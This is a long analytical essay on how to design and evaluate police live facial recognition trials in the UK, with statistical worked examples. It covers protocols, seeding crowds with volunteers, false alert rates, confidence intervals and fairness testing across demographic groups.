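British Transport Police announced its aims before it began scanning faces at London stations in February 2026. Jacques (2025) reported in *BTP to trial use of live facial recognition at stations* that the pilot would evaluate the technology's effectiveness on the railways, its impact on public safety and the public's response. The force's FAQ lists the first two aims but has the technology's suitability for future use instead of the public's response.

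British Transport Police named the algorithm, set the threshold at 0.64 and limited the watchlist to people of interest to its own officers. Its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) also committed it to publishing the numbers of faces scanned and alerts, and the false alert rate, for each deployment. In these respects the pilot was better specified than the West Midlands draft, which had numbers missing.

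However, the pilot's web page, the FAQ, and the policy's sections on objectives and performance gave no criterion for the success or failure of the pilot as a whole. The policy lists many measures without ranking them, including the recognition rate for volunteers, arrests, charges, repeat offenders caught, recorded crime, and downloads and scans of the QR codes on the signs. The force planned to monitor crime around the cameras, but the list names no comparison station without cameras.

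The closest thing to a pass mark is the usual 0.1% guideline for false alerts, which would allow 500 false alerts among 500,000 faces. The one false match reported from the pilot was far below that limit, but the policy sets no minimum number of arrests to weigh against false alerts.

In August the force also added Underground stations to the pilot and extended its end date from August to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). Testing a different environment was reasonable, but a protocol would have made clear whether the new results counted towards the original question.

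### Putting the plan on public record

Organisers can quietly rewrite an unpublished protocol, so outsiders need a dated copy. The UK government's evaluation guidance distinguishes two ways of creating a public record, one of which is study registration. *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink, 2026) describes a registration as needing as little as a title, a short description and an expected publication date. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial, because people know to ask for the results, but it doesn't stop organisers from switching outcome measures.

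Pre-registration goes further by publishing the detailed plan with a date, in a form that nobody can alter. If the plan makes arrests the main measure and the final report opens with public support, any reader can see the change. Pre-registration can also protect the analysts, who can point to the plan when a superior dislikes the results. It doesn't fix a plan whose pass mark is too low, and it only works if somebody compares the plan with the report.

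Central government departments must register their evaluations before collecting data, but this rule does not cover police forces. Forces may also have good reasons not to reveal some details in advance, such as the dates of deployments or who is on a watchlist. They could publish the rest of the protocol and lodge a dated copy of the full version with an outside body. Departments can already do something similar by emailing their plans to the Evaluation Task Force. The government strengthened its advice on pre-registration only in May 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), three months after the railway pilot started.

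### What to borrow from medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. Blumenau and colleagues recommend SPIRIT 2025, a checklist of the minimum contents of a trial protocol, and suggest adapting it for government. Two extensions from 2020 deal with AI, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports of finished trials. Under both, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they use, how inputs are chosen, what skills users need, how the output feeds into decisions and how they plan to analyse errors. All of these items also apply to trials on a street or in a welfare office.

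Evaluators should also decide how to count poor-quality inputs before they know how the choice will affect the results. Suppose volunteers on the watchlist walk past a camera 100 times. The software gets no usable image on 20 of those passes and flags 72 of the other 80. The true positive identification rate is 72% if the unusable passes count as misses and 90% if they are left out. The 72% figure is more useful to a police force that wants to find people on a real street.

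A third standard, DECIDE-AI (2022), covers early, small-scale studies in clinics. Its reporting items include changes to the system during the study and how users improve with practice. Reporting both would have helped in London, where operators became more sceptical of alerts as the trials went on. The items on enrolling patients fit public trials less well, because passers-by do not enrol.

### A model protocol

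The following example is for a police force that wants to know whether live facial recognition helps it arrest wanted people. The numbers are invented, and a real force would set its own using its costs and a sample-size calculation.

| Item | What the force fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy two camera vans in December |
| Main question | Do officers with cameras arrest more people on the watchlist than the same number of officers without them? |
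| Main measure | Arrests for the offence that put the person on the watchlist, per 100 officer-hours |
| System | One named software version, a threshold of 0.64 and the same cameras throughout |
| Comparison | 30 pairs of similar days. A coin toss decides which day in each pair has cameras; on the other, officers look for the same people by their usual methods |
| Sample | Ten officers for six hours a day, giving 1,800 officer-hours with cameras and 1,800 without; 600 passes by volunteers to measure misses |
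| Analysis | The difference between the two arrest rates, with a 95% confidence interval. Every day counts, even if the cameras break down |
| Matching standards | The system flags at least 80% of volunteers' passes and raises at most one false alert per 10,000 faces |
| Success | At least two extra arrests per 100 officer-hours, an interval entirely above zero, and both matching standards met |
| Failure | An interval entirely below two extra arrests, or either matching standard missed |
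| Anything else | Inconclusive: no purchase without a second trial |
| Publication | The protocol four weeks before the first day; results and raw counts within three months of the last, from an independent evaluator |

The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose officers make 18 arrests on the days without cameras, the system meets both matching standards, and arrests are independent. With 54 arrests on the camera days, the gain is 2.0 per 100 officer-hours and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, so the trial succeeds. With 40 arrests, the gain is 1.2 and the interval runs from 0.4 to just over 2, so the trial is inconclusive. With 30, the gain is 0.7 and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 1.4, so the trial fails. Without a protocol, the force could still truthfully announce in this last case that arrests were two-thirds higher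 on the camera days.

### Does a fixed plan stop people learning?

Organisers can't specify everything in advance, because they will learn things during the trial. A force that discovers on the first morning that its cameras face the sun should move them. Blumenau and colleagues advise analysts to change a plan that no longer works, and to record each change and the reason for it. They give the example of an employment support trial whose evaluators published the protocol before the service began, then amended it several times and described every change. A protocol can also include "what if" rules. For instance, if the supplier issues an urgent software update, the force could repeat the volunteer test and report the results from before and after the update separately.

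Teams can make bigger changes if they split the work into phases. Even *Test and Learn* (2026), the UK government's guide to developing policy through repeated small tests, requires teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins, document any changes and keep exploratory testing separate from the final evaluation. In the model protocol, the force could spend eight extra days beforehand trying out camera positions and training its operators. It would publish what it learned, label it exploratory and leave those days out of the main analysis.

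The London alerts show why the second phase matters. In hindsight, a threshold of 0.60 looked better than the 0.55 the Metropolitan Police had used. But a threshold chosen to fit those alerts will probably do less well on new ones. The force could have treated 0.60 as a hypothesis, fixed it in a protocol and tested it on later deployments.

If the supplier releases a better version during the second phase, the force can repeat the volunteer test on it fairly quickly rather than start the trial again. If the matching is at least as good and officers use the system in the same way, the earlier evidence on arrests probably still applies.

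## How can evaluators tell which alerts were right and who was missed?

The London railway pilot raised one alert in its first six months, and it was false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the system had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and raised only that alert. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) counts 18 deployments to the end of July, by which time the total had passed half a million faces with no further alert. These figures exclude the Underground stations, where deployments began on 11 August, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

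Big Brother Watch called the trial a failure, and it did fail to catch any wanted people. But the figures cannot show whether wanted people walked past unrecognised or never came.

### What no correct alerts can mean

Estimating how many wanted people passed the cameras requires knowing how often the software recognises a listed person, which can't be worked out from the pilot's totals. The best available figure comes from a 2022 street test, in which the software recognised volunteers on 79% of their passes at the pilot's threshold of 0.64 (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). If it did as well in the stations, it would miss three wanted people in a row less than 1% of the time (0.21³), so hardly any can have passed. If crowds and old photographs cut the rate to 20%, it would miss ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A badly aimed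 camera could miss every wanted person, however many passed.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the railway pilot's lack of correct alerts. Essex Police list 16 deployments on their website, with 145 alerts among about 281,000 faces, and count every alert as correct. At that rate, half a million railway passengers would have produced about 260 correct alerts, so something about the railway pilot must have been different. Its watchlist covered only serious offences, and wanted people could have read the advance notices or used the alternative routes that the force kept open. The software may also have worked badly in the stations.

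A spokesperson for the force said it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). The threshold probably explains little of the result, because raising it from 0.60 to 0.64 in the 2022 test reduced recognition only from 85% to 79%.

The spokesperson also said that officers had made 13 arrests during the deployments without the software's help, some for breaching Criminal Behaviour Orders. Four people were arrested because other forces wanted them. These arrests offered an easy way to check for misses. If anyone arrested was on that day's watchlist and had walked past the camera, the software had missed them. Those wanted by other forces probably weren't on the watchlist, because the force listed only people of interest to its own officers. But the list could include people under court orders, so the others are worth checking. Somebody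 has to check on the day, before the police delete the list.

### Alerts get checked and silence does not

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious, they learn how many suspicious scans were right, but not how many tumours the scans missed. Police officers likewise check the identities of people the software flags, and nobody checks the rest.

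Suppose 100 wanted people walk past a camera. One system flags 60 of them and another flags six, and neither flags anyone else. Both have a precision of 100%, so a police force that looked only at the alerts would think them equally accurate.

A trial may produce no alerts to check. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a UK government data release, covers three days at the port of Holyhead in Wales. The system detected 2,038 faces, searched for 1,942 people and raised no alerts, and the release gives the incorrect alert rate as 0. Software that counted faces and never matched anybody would have produced the same figures. The whole Holyhead trial, with eight deployments and about 7,500 faces, led to two interventions, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The headline is accurate, but having no false alerts is weak evidence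 when there were hardly any alerts.

Even the alerts may go unchecked. In the London trials, officers never checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people flagged. The Essex force counts all 145 of its alerts as correct, but only 118 led to what it calls a positive intervention. It defines a false alert as one that an operator or officer finds to be wrong, so an unresolved alert can presumably count as correct. If the other 27 were all wrong, precision would be 81%. It is probably much higher, since officers may have failed to reach some people whom the software had correctly recognised.

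The table lists one Essex deployment with no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have filled in the table incorrectly.

A trial can deal with most of this by recording four outcomes separately: identity confirmed, identity disproved, rejected from the images, and never resolved. It can then publish precision as a range. A second examiner who doesn't know the operator's decision could also compare the rejected image pairs before the police delete them. This comparison is less certain than an identity check, but it avoids stopping people whom the operator thinks are innocent.

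### Seeding a crowd, step by step

Evaluators need seeding to find the people the software missed, because none of these checks will identify them. The National Physical Laboratory did this on a large scale in 2022 for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

1. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly through agencies that supply actors and extras, plus some police cadets. (Mansfield's original report counts 405.)
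2. Staff photographed each volunteer in the style of a custody photograph, with even lighting and a plain background.
3. The volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments in Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff. The police left them off the live watchlists so that their alerts would not interrupt the operation.
4. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times and had a badge scanned for every walk, which gave 3,988 logged passes. A round trip took at least a minute, because the software ignored repeat alerts for the same person within 30 seconds.
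5. Staff later replayed the saved video against a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs. If the log showed a pass and the software had not recognised the volunteer, they counted a miss.
6. They replayed the video against the filler images alone. None of the volunteers was now on the list, so any match with a volunteer was a false alert. Staff had also looked for volunteers who appeared in the custody photographs and removed four people from the filler set.

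The same walks therefore provided both error rates. At a threshold of 0.60, with the face-detection settings adjusted, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of passes and wrongly flagged them on 0.30%.

An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past, but Mansfield discarded their matches because some of these people might have been in the custody photographs and nobody could check. The false positive rate is therefore based on about 4,000 passes by known people. That is far fewer than police forces usually quote, but the evaluators knew the right answer for each pass.

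Seeding also revealed a fault in Cardiff. The cameras failed when the temperature reached 33°C, and staff quickly set up a replacement without adjusting it as they normally would. The software then recognised far fewer volunteers. Staff traced the problem to small, badly angled faces, changed the detection settings and replayed the video, which brought the results back to normal. Without the volunteers, the police would probably have seen few alerts and not suspected a fault.

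Testing with volunteers also showed that the software missed shorter people more often in a crowd. On the busiest day, it recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because other pedestrians hid shorter people from the camera. The same problem could occur at a railway station during rush hour.

### How false alerts grow with the watchlist

The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 images, far more than any police force had used, because false alerts on a normal list would have been too rare to count. At the rate it estimated for 1,000 images, 4,000 passes would produce an average of 0.07 false alerts. With the full filler set, the passes produced 12.

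To convert the results to a normal list, the laboratory used a simple rule. If *N* is the number of images, *T* the threshold and *c* the factor by which the list grows, then:

FPIR(*c* × *N*, *T*) ≈ *c* × FPIR(*N*, *T*)

TPIR(*c* × *N*, *T*) ≈ TPIR(*N*, *T*)

If an unlisted passer-by has a chance *q* of a false match with any one image, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* images is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When that chance is small, it is very close to *N* × *q*, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. A listed person, however, needs to match only their own photograph. Adding strangers to the list doesn't change the similarity score for that match, and matters only if one of the strangers scores higher.

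In the 2022 test, a list of 178,000 images produced a false positive rate of 0.30%. Scaling that rate in proportion to list size gives about 0.017% for a list of 10,000 images, or one false alert in 6,000 passes. For 1,000 images, it gives one in 60,000. The expected true positive rate is 89% at all three list sizes.

The rule is inaccurate when false alerts are common. If 40% of unlisted people trigger a false alert, doubling the list raises the figure to 64% rather than doubling it to 80%. The rule also works only if the shorter list has the same mix of faces. The filler set had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, but the mix on a police watchlist depends on whom the police are looking for. Mansfield therefore also made estimates that scaled each group according to its share of arrests.

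Mixing up the list sizes can badly distort a decision. Essex Police say the risk of a false alert is below 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The two figures match results for different list sizes in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested the software used in Essex on the 2022 footage. The false alert rate was 0.17%, as observed with a list of 180,000 images, and one in 57,000, as estimated for a list of 1,800.

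The advice to Essex Police that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points probably has the same problem, because an increase of that size fits the results for a list of 180,000 images, and Essex lists have about 2,300. On a day with 20,000 passers-by, that increase would mean 46 extra false alerts, but scaled to the real list it would mean fewer than one. The force might still sensibly keep its threshold at 55, but lowering it seems likely to add far fewer false alerts than the advice suggested.

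### Where seeding flatters the software

The volunteers were easier to recognise than many wanted people would be. Staff told them to walk through the part of the street where the cameras worked best and not to look down at their phones. Some wore hats and sunglasses, but nobody was trying to avoid being seen. The laboratory reasonably wanted to test the software on faces it could be expected to process, but a police force also needs to know how many people pass the cameras without their faces being captured clearly enough.

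The watchlist photographs were also better, because staff took them on the day of the walks. A police force may have only a ten-year-old custody photograph or a picture from social media. Mansfield acknowledges that recent photographs probably raise the recognition rate. All five days were bright and sunny, so the results don't show how well the system works in rain or on a dark January afternoon.

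These choices can matter a great deal. In a separate test by Cambridge researchers, the Essex system recognised only about half of the people on its watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

Berlin's volunteers behaved more naturally. They carried transmitters through the station over many months of ordinary life, and nobody told them how to walk. The trial therefore covered winter as well as summer, and tired commuters as well as alert ones. But the transmitter record is less exact than a badge scan after a supervised walk, because it shows only that somebody was nearby. If a volunteer walks behind a pillar, the record may show a miss even though the camera never had a view of their face.

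A police force could combine the two methods by giving transmitters to regular commuters, putting photographs of different ages on the watchlist and checking a sample of the apparent misses against the video. It should do this at the sites it plans to use, since the true positive rate in 2022 ranged from 83% to 94% across five days.

### Counting the faces

A false positive rate also needs a reliable denominator, and police forces usually use the software's own count of faces. Published totals for Essex show why somebody should audit that count. They come from the force itself, Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* and Big Brother Watch.

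| Total | Described as | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 108,000 | Faces scanned | 76 deployments | Essex Police |
| About 281,000 | Faces seen | 16 deployments listed on the same web page | Sum of Essex Police figures |
| 383,356 | Match attempts | 38 deployments from October 2023 to early 2025 | Biometric Update |
| 2.2 million | Faces scanned | 2024 and 2025 | Statewatch, citing the Guardian |
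| 2.5 million | People scanned | Until the force paused its deployments | Big Brother Watch |

The last three totals could all be right, because they cover different periods. The figure of 108,000 is probably out of date or a mistake, because it cannot cover 76 deployments if 16 of them already add up to 281,000. Essex Police report four false alerts, so the false alert rate is one in 27,000 faces with the smallest total and one in 550,000 with 2.2 million.

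Calling the largest total "people" is also inaccurate, because it can include the same person more than once. Essex has fewer than two million residents, and a shopper who passes the cameras on three Saturdays counts three times. Somebody who walks past two cameras may count twice on a single pass. The National Physical Laboratory merged such duplicates before calculating its rates, but a police force that relies on the software's raw count may not do so.

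The records can also contain small errors. One Essex entry lists the number of faces as "9.469", with a full stop instead of a comma, which a spreadsheet would read as about nine. Another lists exactly 1,000, which looks like an estimate.

An audit can take little staff time. In 2022, staff counted the people walking towards the cameras in one minute of every half-hour of video and multiplied by 30 to estimate the total. Evaluators could compare such a count with the software's count for the same minutes. If a person counts 80 people and the software counts 50 faces, 30 people may have passed without the software checking their faces. If the software counts 120, it is probably counting some people twice, which makes the false positive rate look lower than it is.

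### When police activity creates the record

With facial recognition, there is at least a definite answer to who walked past. Evaluators of crime-prediction software have a harder problem, because they usually check its predictions against recorded crime, and which crimes get recorded depends partly on where the police look.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug deals a month. Officers patrol the first twice as often and record 20 deals there and ten in the second. Software trained on these records ranks the first neighbourhood as riskier, so the police move more patrols there. The next month they record 24 deals in the first and six in the second. These records seem to confirm the prediction, even though drug dealing was equally common in both places. This is verification bias again, since the police look hardest where the software has raised an alert.

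The problem is smaller for crimes that victims report themselves. Someone whose house has been burgled will often call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, sometimes just to make an insurance claim. Evaluators can therefore test predictions against burglaries and calls from the public, and keep these separate from offences that officers discover on patrol. Victims in some neighbourhoods may be less willing to call the police, so these records may also miss some crimes. Surveys that ask residents about crimes they never reported can help measure the gap, though rarely for an area as small as a few streets.

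The police could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places that the software ranked as low risk. This has the same purpose as seeding, because it produces evidence about places that would otherwise get little attention. If officers find as much drug dealing per hour there as in the high-risk places, the software is not much help in identifying where dealing happens.

Patrols can also make a good prediction look wrong. If the software correctly predicts a burglary and a police car scares the burglar away, the records show no crime, and an evaluator would count a false alarm. To avoid this, the police could run the software for a while without showing anyone its predictions, then compare them with the burglaries that victims report.

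## How many people and errors does a trial need to observe?

A trial may produce too few alerts to support a conclusion, even if evaluators know whether each one was correct. The six London deployments that Fussey and Murray observed probably scanned about 34,000 faces, but the estimate of how often an alert was right comes from only 42 alerts.

### Count the events, not the faces

Officers confirmed eight of those 42 alerts, or 19%. Six more deployments with the same software and similar crowds would have given a somewhat different figure by luck alone. A 95% confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. Analysts calculate it with a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. One common method, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every possible true precision *p* that satisfies:

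|8/42 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 42)

Values from about 10% to 33% pass. Officers checked the identities of 22 people and found eight correct matches, which gives an interval of about 20% to 57%.

The formula does not include the number of faces scanned. If ten times as many people had walked past and triggered the same 42 alerts, the false positive identification rate would have been much lower, but the interval for precision would still have been 10% to 33%. To estimate precision to within five percentage points, the police would have needed about 240 alerts, or 34 deployments at the same number of alerts per deployment.

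The interval also accounts only for chance, and it was calculated as if all 20 unchecked alerts were wrong. If all 20 were right, the interval would be 52% to 79%, so the range is 10% to 79% if we assume nothing about them. Checking more identities would have narrowed that range more than scanning more faces would have.

The precision of a rare-error estimate also depends on the number of independent errors observed. With 100 errors, the margin is about 20% of the estimate in either direction, and with 25 it is about 40%, even if the cameras scanned millions of faces. With fewer than about ten errors, this approximation becomes unreliable and analysts need an exact calculation.

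### When there is one error, or none

The true error rate can be above zero even when a trial observes no errors. After *n* independent passes with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of *n* passes without an error is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

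At Holyhead in November 2025, the cameras detected 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. The false positive rate could still have been as high as 1 in 680, which is worse than the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. A trial needs about 3,000 independent passes without a false alert to show that a system meets that limit, and about 300,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The Metropolitan Police's six-month Croydon pilot, which used cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture, covered many more people. Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people walking past. When a trial records one error, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of errors is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing those limits by 470,000 gives a false alert rate between 1 in 19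 million and 1 in 84,000.

Even the highest rate in that range is far below the College's limit, so the figures strongly support the claim that false alerts were rare in Croydon. They don't show whether the fixed cameras were more accurate than the force's vans. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives the force's total for 2025 as 12 false alerts among more than three million faces, or about 1 in 250,000. At that rate, 470,000 passes would produce 1.9 false alerts on average, and one or none about 44% of the time.

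### Why ten walks are not ten people

All these calculations assume that each pass is an independent test. In Croydon, many of the 470,000 passes were probably by the same shoppers and commuters on different days. Someone who is easy for the software to recognise on Monday will probably be easy to recognise on Tuesday, so their second pass adds less information than a pass by someone new.

The 401 volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 street test walked past the cameras about ten times each. To work out how much those passes are worth, evaluators need the correlation between one person's results, written ρ. It is 0 if one walk gives no clue to that person's next result, and 1 if each person gets the same result every time. For *m* walks per person:

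design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of passes by the design effect gives the number of independent passes that would be equally informative. With ten walks each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so about 4,000 passes provide as much information as about 730 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would provide as much as 401.

Evaluators can estimate ρ from their own results. In Mansfield's study of the Metropolitan Police's software, the volunteers' individual recognition rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice what chance alone would produce over ten walks. That implies a ρ of about 0.4, which makes the passes equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 evaluation of the software used in Essex gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for the recognition rate, compared with about 0.5 if the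 passes had been independent. That implies a ρ of about 0.27, which makes the passes equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones.

False alerts can cluster in the same way. In the 2026 evaluation, three people caused all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, and the published group rates imply that one woman caused five of them. Reporting only the number of false alerts would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

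The problem also affects hospital records. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, compares racial groups in such records. The two smallest groups had 43 and 31 stays that led to a readmission, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, argue that researchers have often overlooked the combination of dependent data and low error rates. For software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, they showed that the amount of dependence affects both the width of a confidence interval and how often it contains the true error rate. A trial report should therefore give the number of people as well as the number of passes, and treat the person as the unit of analysis.

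### Telling two groups apart

Comparing groups takes many more people than estimating one overall rate. In the 2026 evaluation, the software recognised Black men on 94% of passes and White men on 86%, the highest and lowest rates among six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Suppose a new trial needs an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (a statistical power of 80%) at the usual 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and each person walks past once, each group needs about:

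*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Rates of 94% and 86% give 7.85 × 0.1768 ÷ 0.0064, or about 217 people per group. The 2022 data set had 51 Black men and 86 White men. If each had walked past once, the power would have been about 36%, so the test would have missed a real eight-point gap nearly two times in three.

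Ten walks each help considerably, but the benefit depends on ρ.

| | ρ = 0.27 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People needed per group, one walk each | 217 | 217 |
| People needed per group, ten walks each | 75 | 120 |
| People needed per group, unlimited walks | 59 | 109 |
| Power with 51 and 86 people, ten walks each | 78% | 58% |

Most of the possible benefit of repeated walks comes from each volunteer's first ten. Further walks only add information about the same faces, so evaluators should spend any spare money on recruiting more volunteers. Smaller gaps also require much larger trials to detect. A trial would need over 1,000 people per group, with one walk each, to tell 90% from 86%.

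*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone, in which a group has too few members for a test to detect discrimination, however large the observed gap. In slightly larger groups, a test can detect only extreme gaps. If a system rejects 40% of people overall, for example, a group of ten needs eight rejections before the result counts as significant. Organisers can work out these limits before a trial and announce which groups the trial can compare.

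### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Analysts usually compare groups by calculating a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups were really the same. If the p-value is below 5%, they call the gap statistically significant. A higher p-value may mean that the groups are alike or the trial was too small to tell.

In Mansfield's study, for example, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and the other groups on 90% at a threshold of 0.60. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 14 points, so the software might recognise Black women about as often as the other groups or miss them more than twice as often.

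Mansfield nevertheless classed the recognition rates as equitable, because one of his criteria was that the variation between groups was not statistically significant. Under this criterion, a smaller trial is more likely to find the software equitable, because it is less likely to detect a real gap. A witness told MPs in 2023 that the rates for Asian women (91%) and Black women (83%) were "really quite close", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The study didn't establish whether the true rates are close.

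An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The organisers first state a margin, the largest gap they would accept, and the software passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With a margin of five points, the whole confidence interval (90% in the usual version of the test, known as TOST) has to lie between −5 and +5. The result for Black women would be inconclusive, because the interval includes gaps both smaller and larger than five points.

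*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies this approach to software that sets prices. If the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin, the model gets "Insufficient Information" instead of a pass. This gives organisers who want a pass a reason to collect more data, and they can estimate how much they need from a pilot sample or past records.

A gap can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *Same Model, Different People* includes a model with a gap between men and women of 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.6. The interval excludes zero but lies within the study's five-point margin, so the model passed. But when the researchers ran the model with less precise arithmetic, a common way to save computing power, the p-value for equivalence rose from 0.0012 to 0.089 and the model no longer passed.

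Showing equivalence takes many volunteers. If the software recognises both groups on 89% of passes, a trial needs about 670 people per group, walking once each, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a five-point margin. With ten walks each, it needs about 310 per group if ρ is 0.4. Mansfield had 111 Black volunteers and 170 White ones. With a ten-point margin and ten walks each, about 80 people per group would be enough, but the police would have to defend a ten-point gap as acceptable. Choosing the margin is a judgement about fairness, and organisers should make it before they see the results.

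### Six groups make fifteen comparisons

Six groups can be paired in 15 ways, and each extra comparison adds a chance of an accidental finding, just as each extra outcome measure does. If the software treated all six groups alike, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 54% if the tests were independent, and somewhat lower here because the pairs share groups. A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 15 pairs would need a p-value below about 0.3% to count as significant.

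The correction also makes real gaps harder to find. Mansfield explained this trade-off and did not apply a correction. That was the stricter choice for this study, because a correction would have made it easier for the software to count as equitable.

The choice of test can change the conclusion, as the gap between Black and White men in the 2026 evaluation shows. One test across all six groups gave a p-value of 0.15, so the laboratory reported no significant variation. But the gap between those two groups is about three times its standard error, and comparing them directly gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still significant after correcting for the 15 possible pairs of groups. If the protocol had named the important comparisons, nobody would have to choose between these results afterwards.

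Even a statistically significant gap in recognition rates between groups may come from differences between trial days rather than between faces. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July than on the other days, and the software recognised people most often that day. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not fix this. Evaluators need to spread each group evenly across the days and sites.

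### The dispute over seven people

In August 2025, Pete Fussey criticised the Metropolitan Police for using Mansfield's study to say that its system had no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 0.60 or higher. He told the Guardian that the police were drawing decisive conclusions from "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He called this a weak statistical basis for universal claims about a system that had analysed millions of faces.

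Seven is actually the number of people. At 0.60, the software's default threshold, it wrongly flagged seven volunteers, who caused 12 false alerts between them. Four were Asian and three were Black. None was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. The study gives these counts of wrongly flagged people:

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
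| 0.60, default face detection | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, adjusted face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of passes | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The Metropolitan Police reported the study's conclusion accurately. Mansfield found a significant imbalance at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 but not at 0.60 or above, and recommended using 0.60 or higher where possible. The force's website describes the study as impartial, scientifically underpinned and evidence-based. The study was unusually careful in some respects, because the laboratory agreed its test strategy in advance and knew who every volunteer was.

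Fussey is right that seven people are too few to rule out bias. If Black volunteers were three times as likely as everyone else to be wrongly flagged, about 55% of the people flagged would be Black, compared with 29% if the risks were equal. With seven people flagged, at least five would have to be Black for the result to be significant. Even with a threefold difference, that would happen only about 32% of the time, so the study would usually have missed it.

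The seven cases are also more suspicious than "not statistically significant" suggests. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. That comparison deserves somewhat less weight because people think of it only after seeing the results. Mansfield may also have used a test less sensitive to this pattern.

Age is a clearer case. All seven people were between 21 and 30. The study used four age groups, and the chance of all seven falling into the same one is about 1 in 4,000. That is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that false alerts at this threshold were equitable by age, though another factor, such as the mix of volunteers on a particular day, may explain the clustering.

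The absence of false alerts at 0.64 doesn't settle the question either. Mansfield wrote that the false positive rate there was zero for every group, but by the rule of three, up to 2.7% of people like the 111 Black volunteers could still trigger a false alert over ten walks against the study's very large watchlist. A higher threshold almost certainly reduces false alerts for everyone, but it may not remove the relative difference between groups. The counts at 0.58 and 0.56 suggest that some difference probably remains at 0.60.

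The force's best argument is that the risk is small for everybody. For a watchlist of 10,000 images at a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield estimated a false alert rate of 1 in 4,300 for Black men and less than 1 in 10,000 for White men. At that rate, a Black man who passed the cameras once a week would get a false alert about once in 80 years. The police could reasonably argue that this difference is acceptable, but they would need to defend it as small instead of saying that the study found none.

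Others had raised similar doubts. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), by Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, records that participants at a workshop the force co-hosted questioned the study's standard deviation and statistical significance. At the 2023 parliamentary hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called the tests "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

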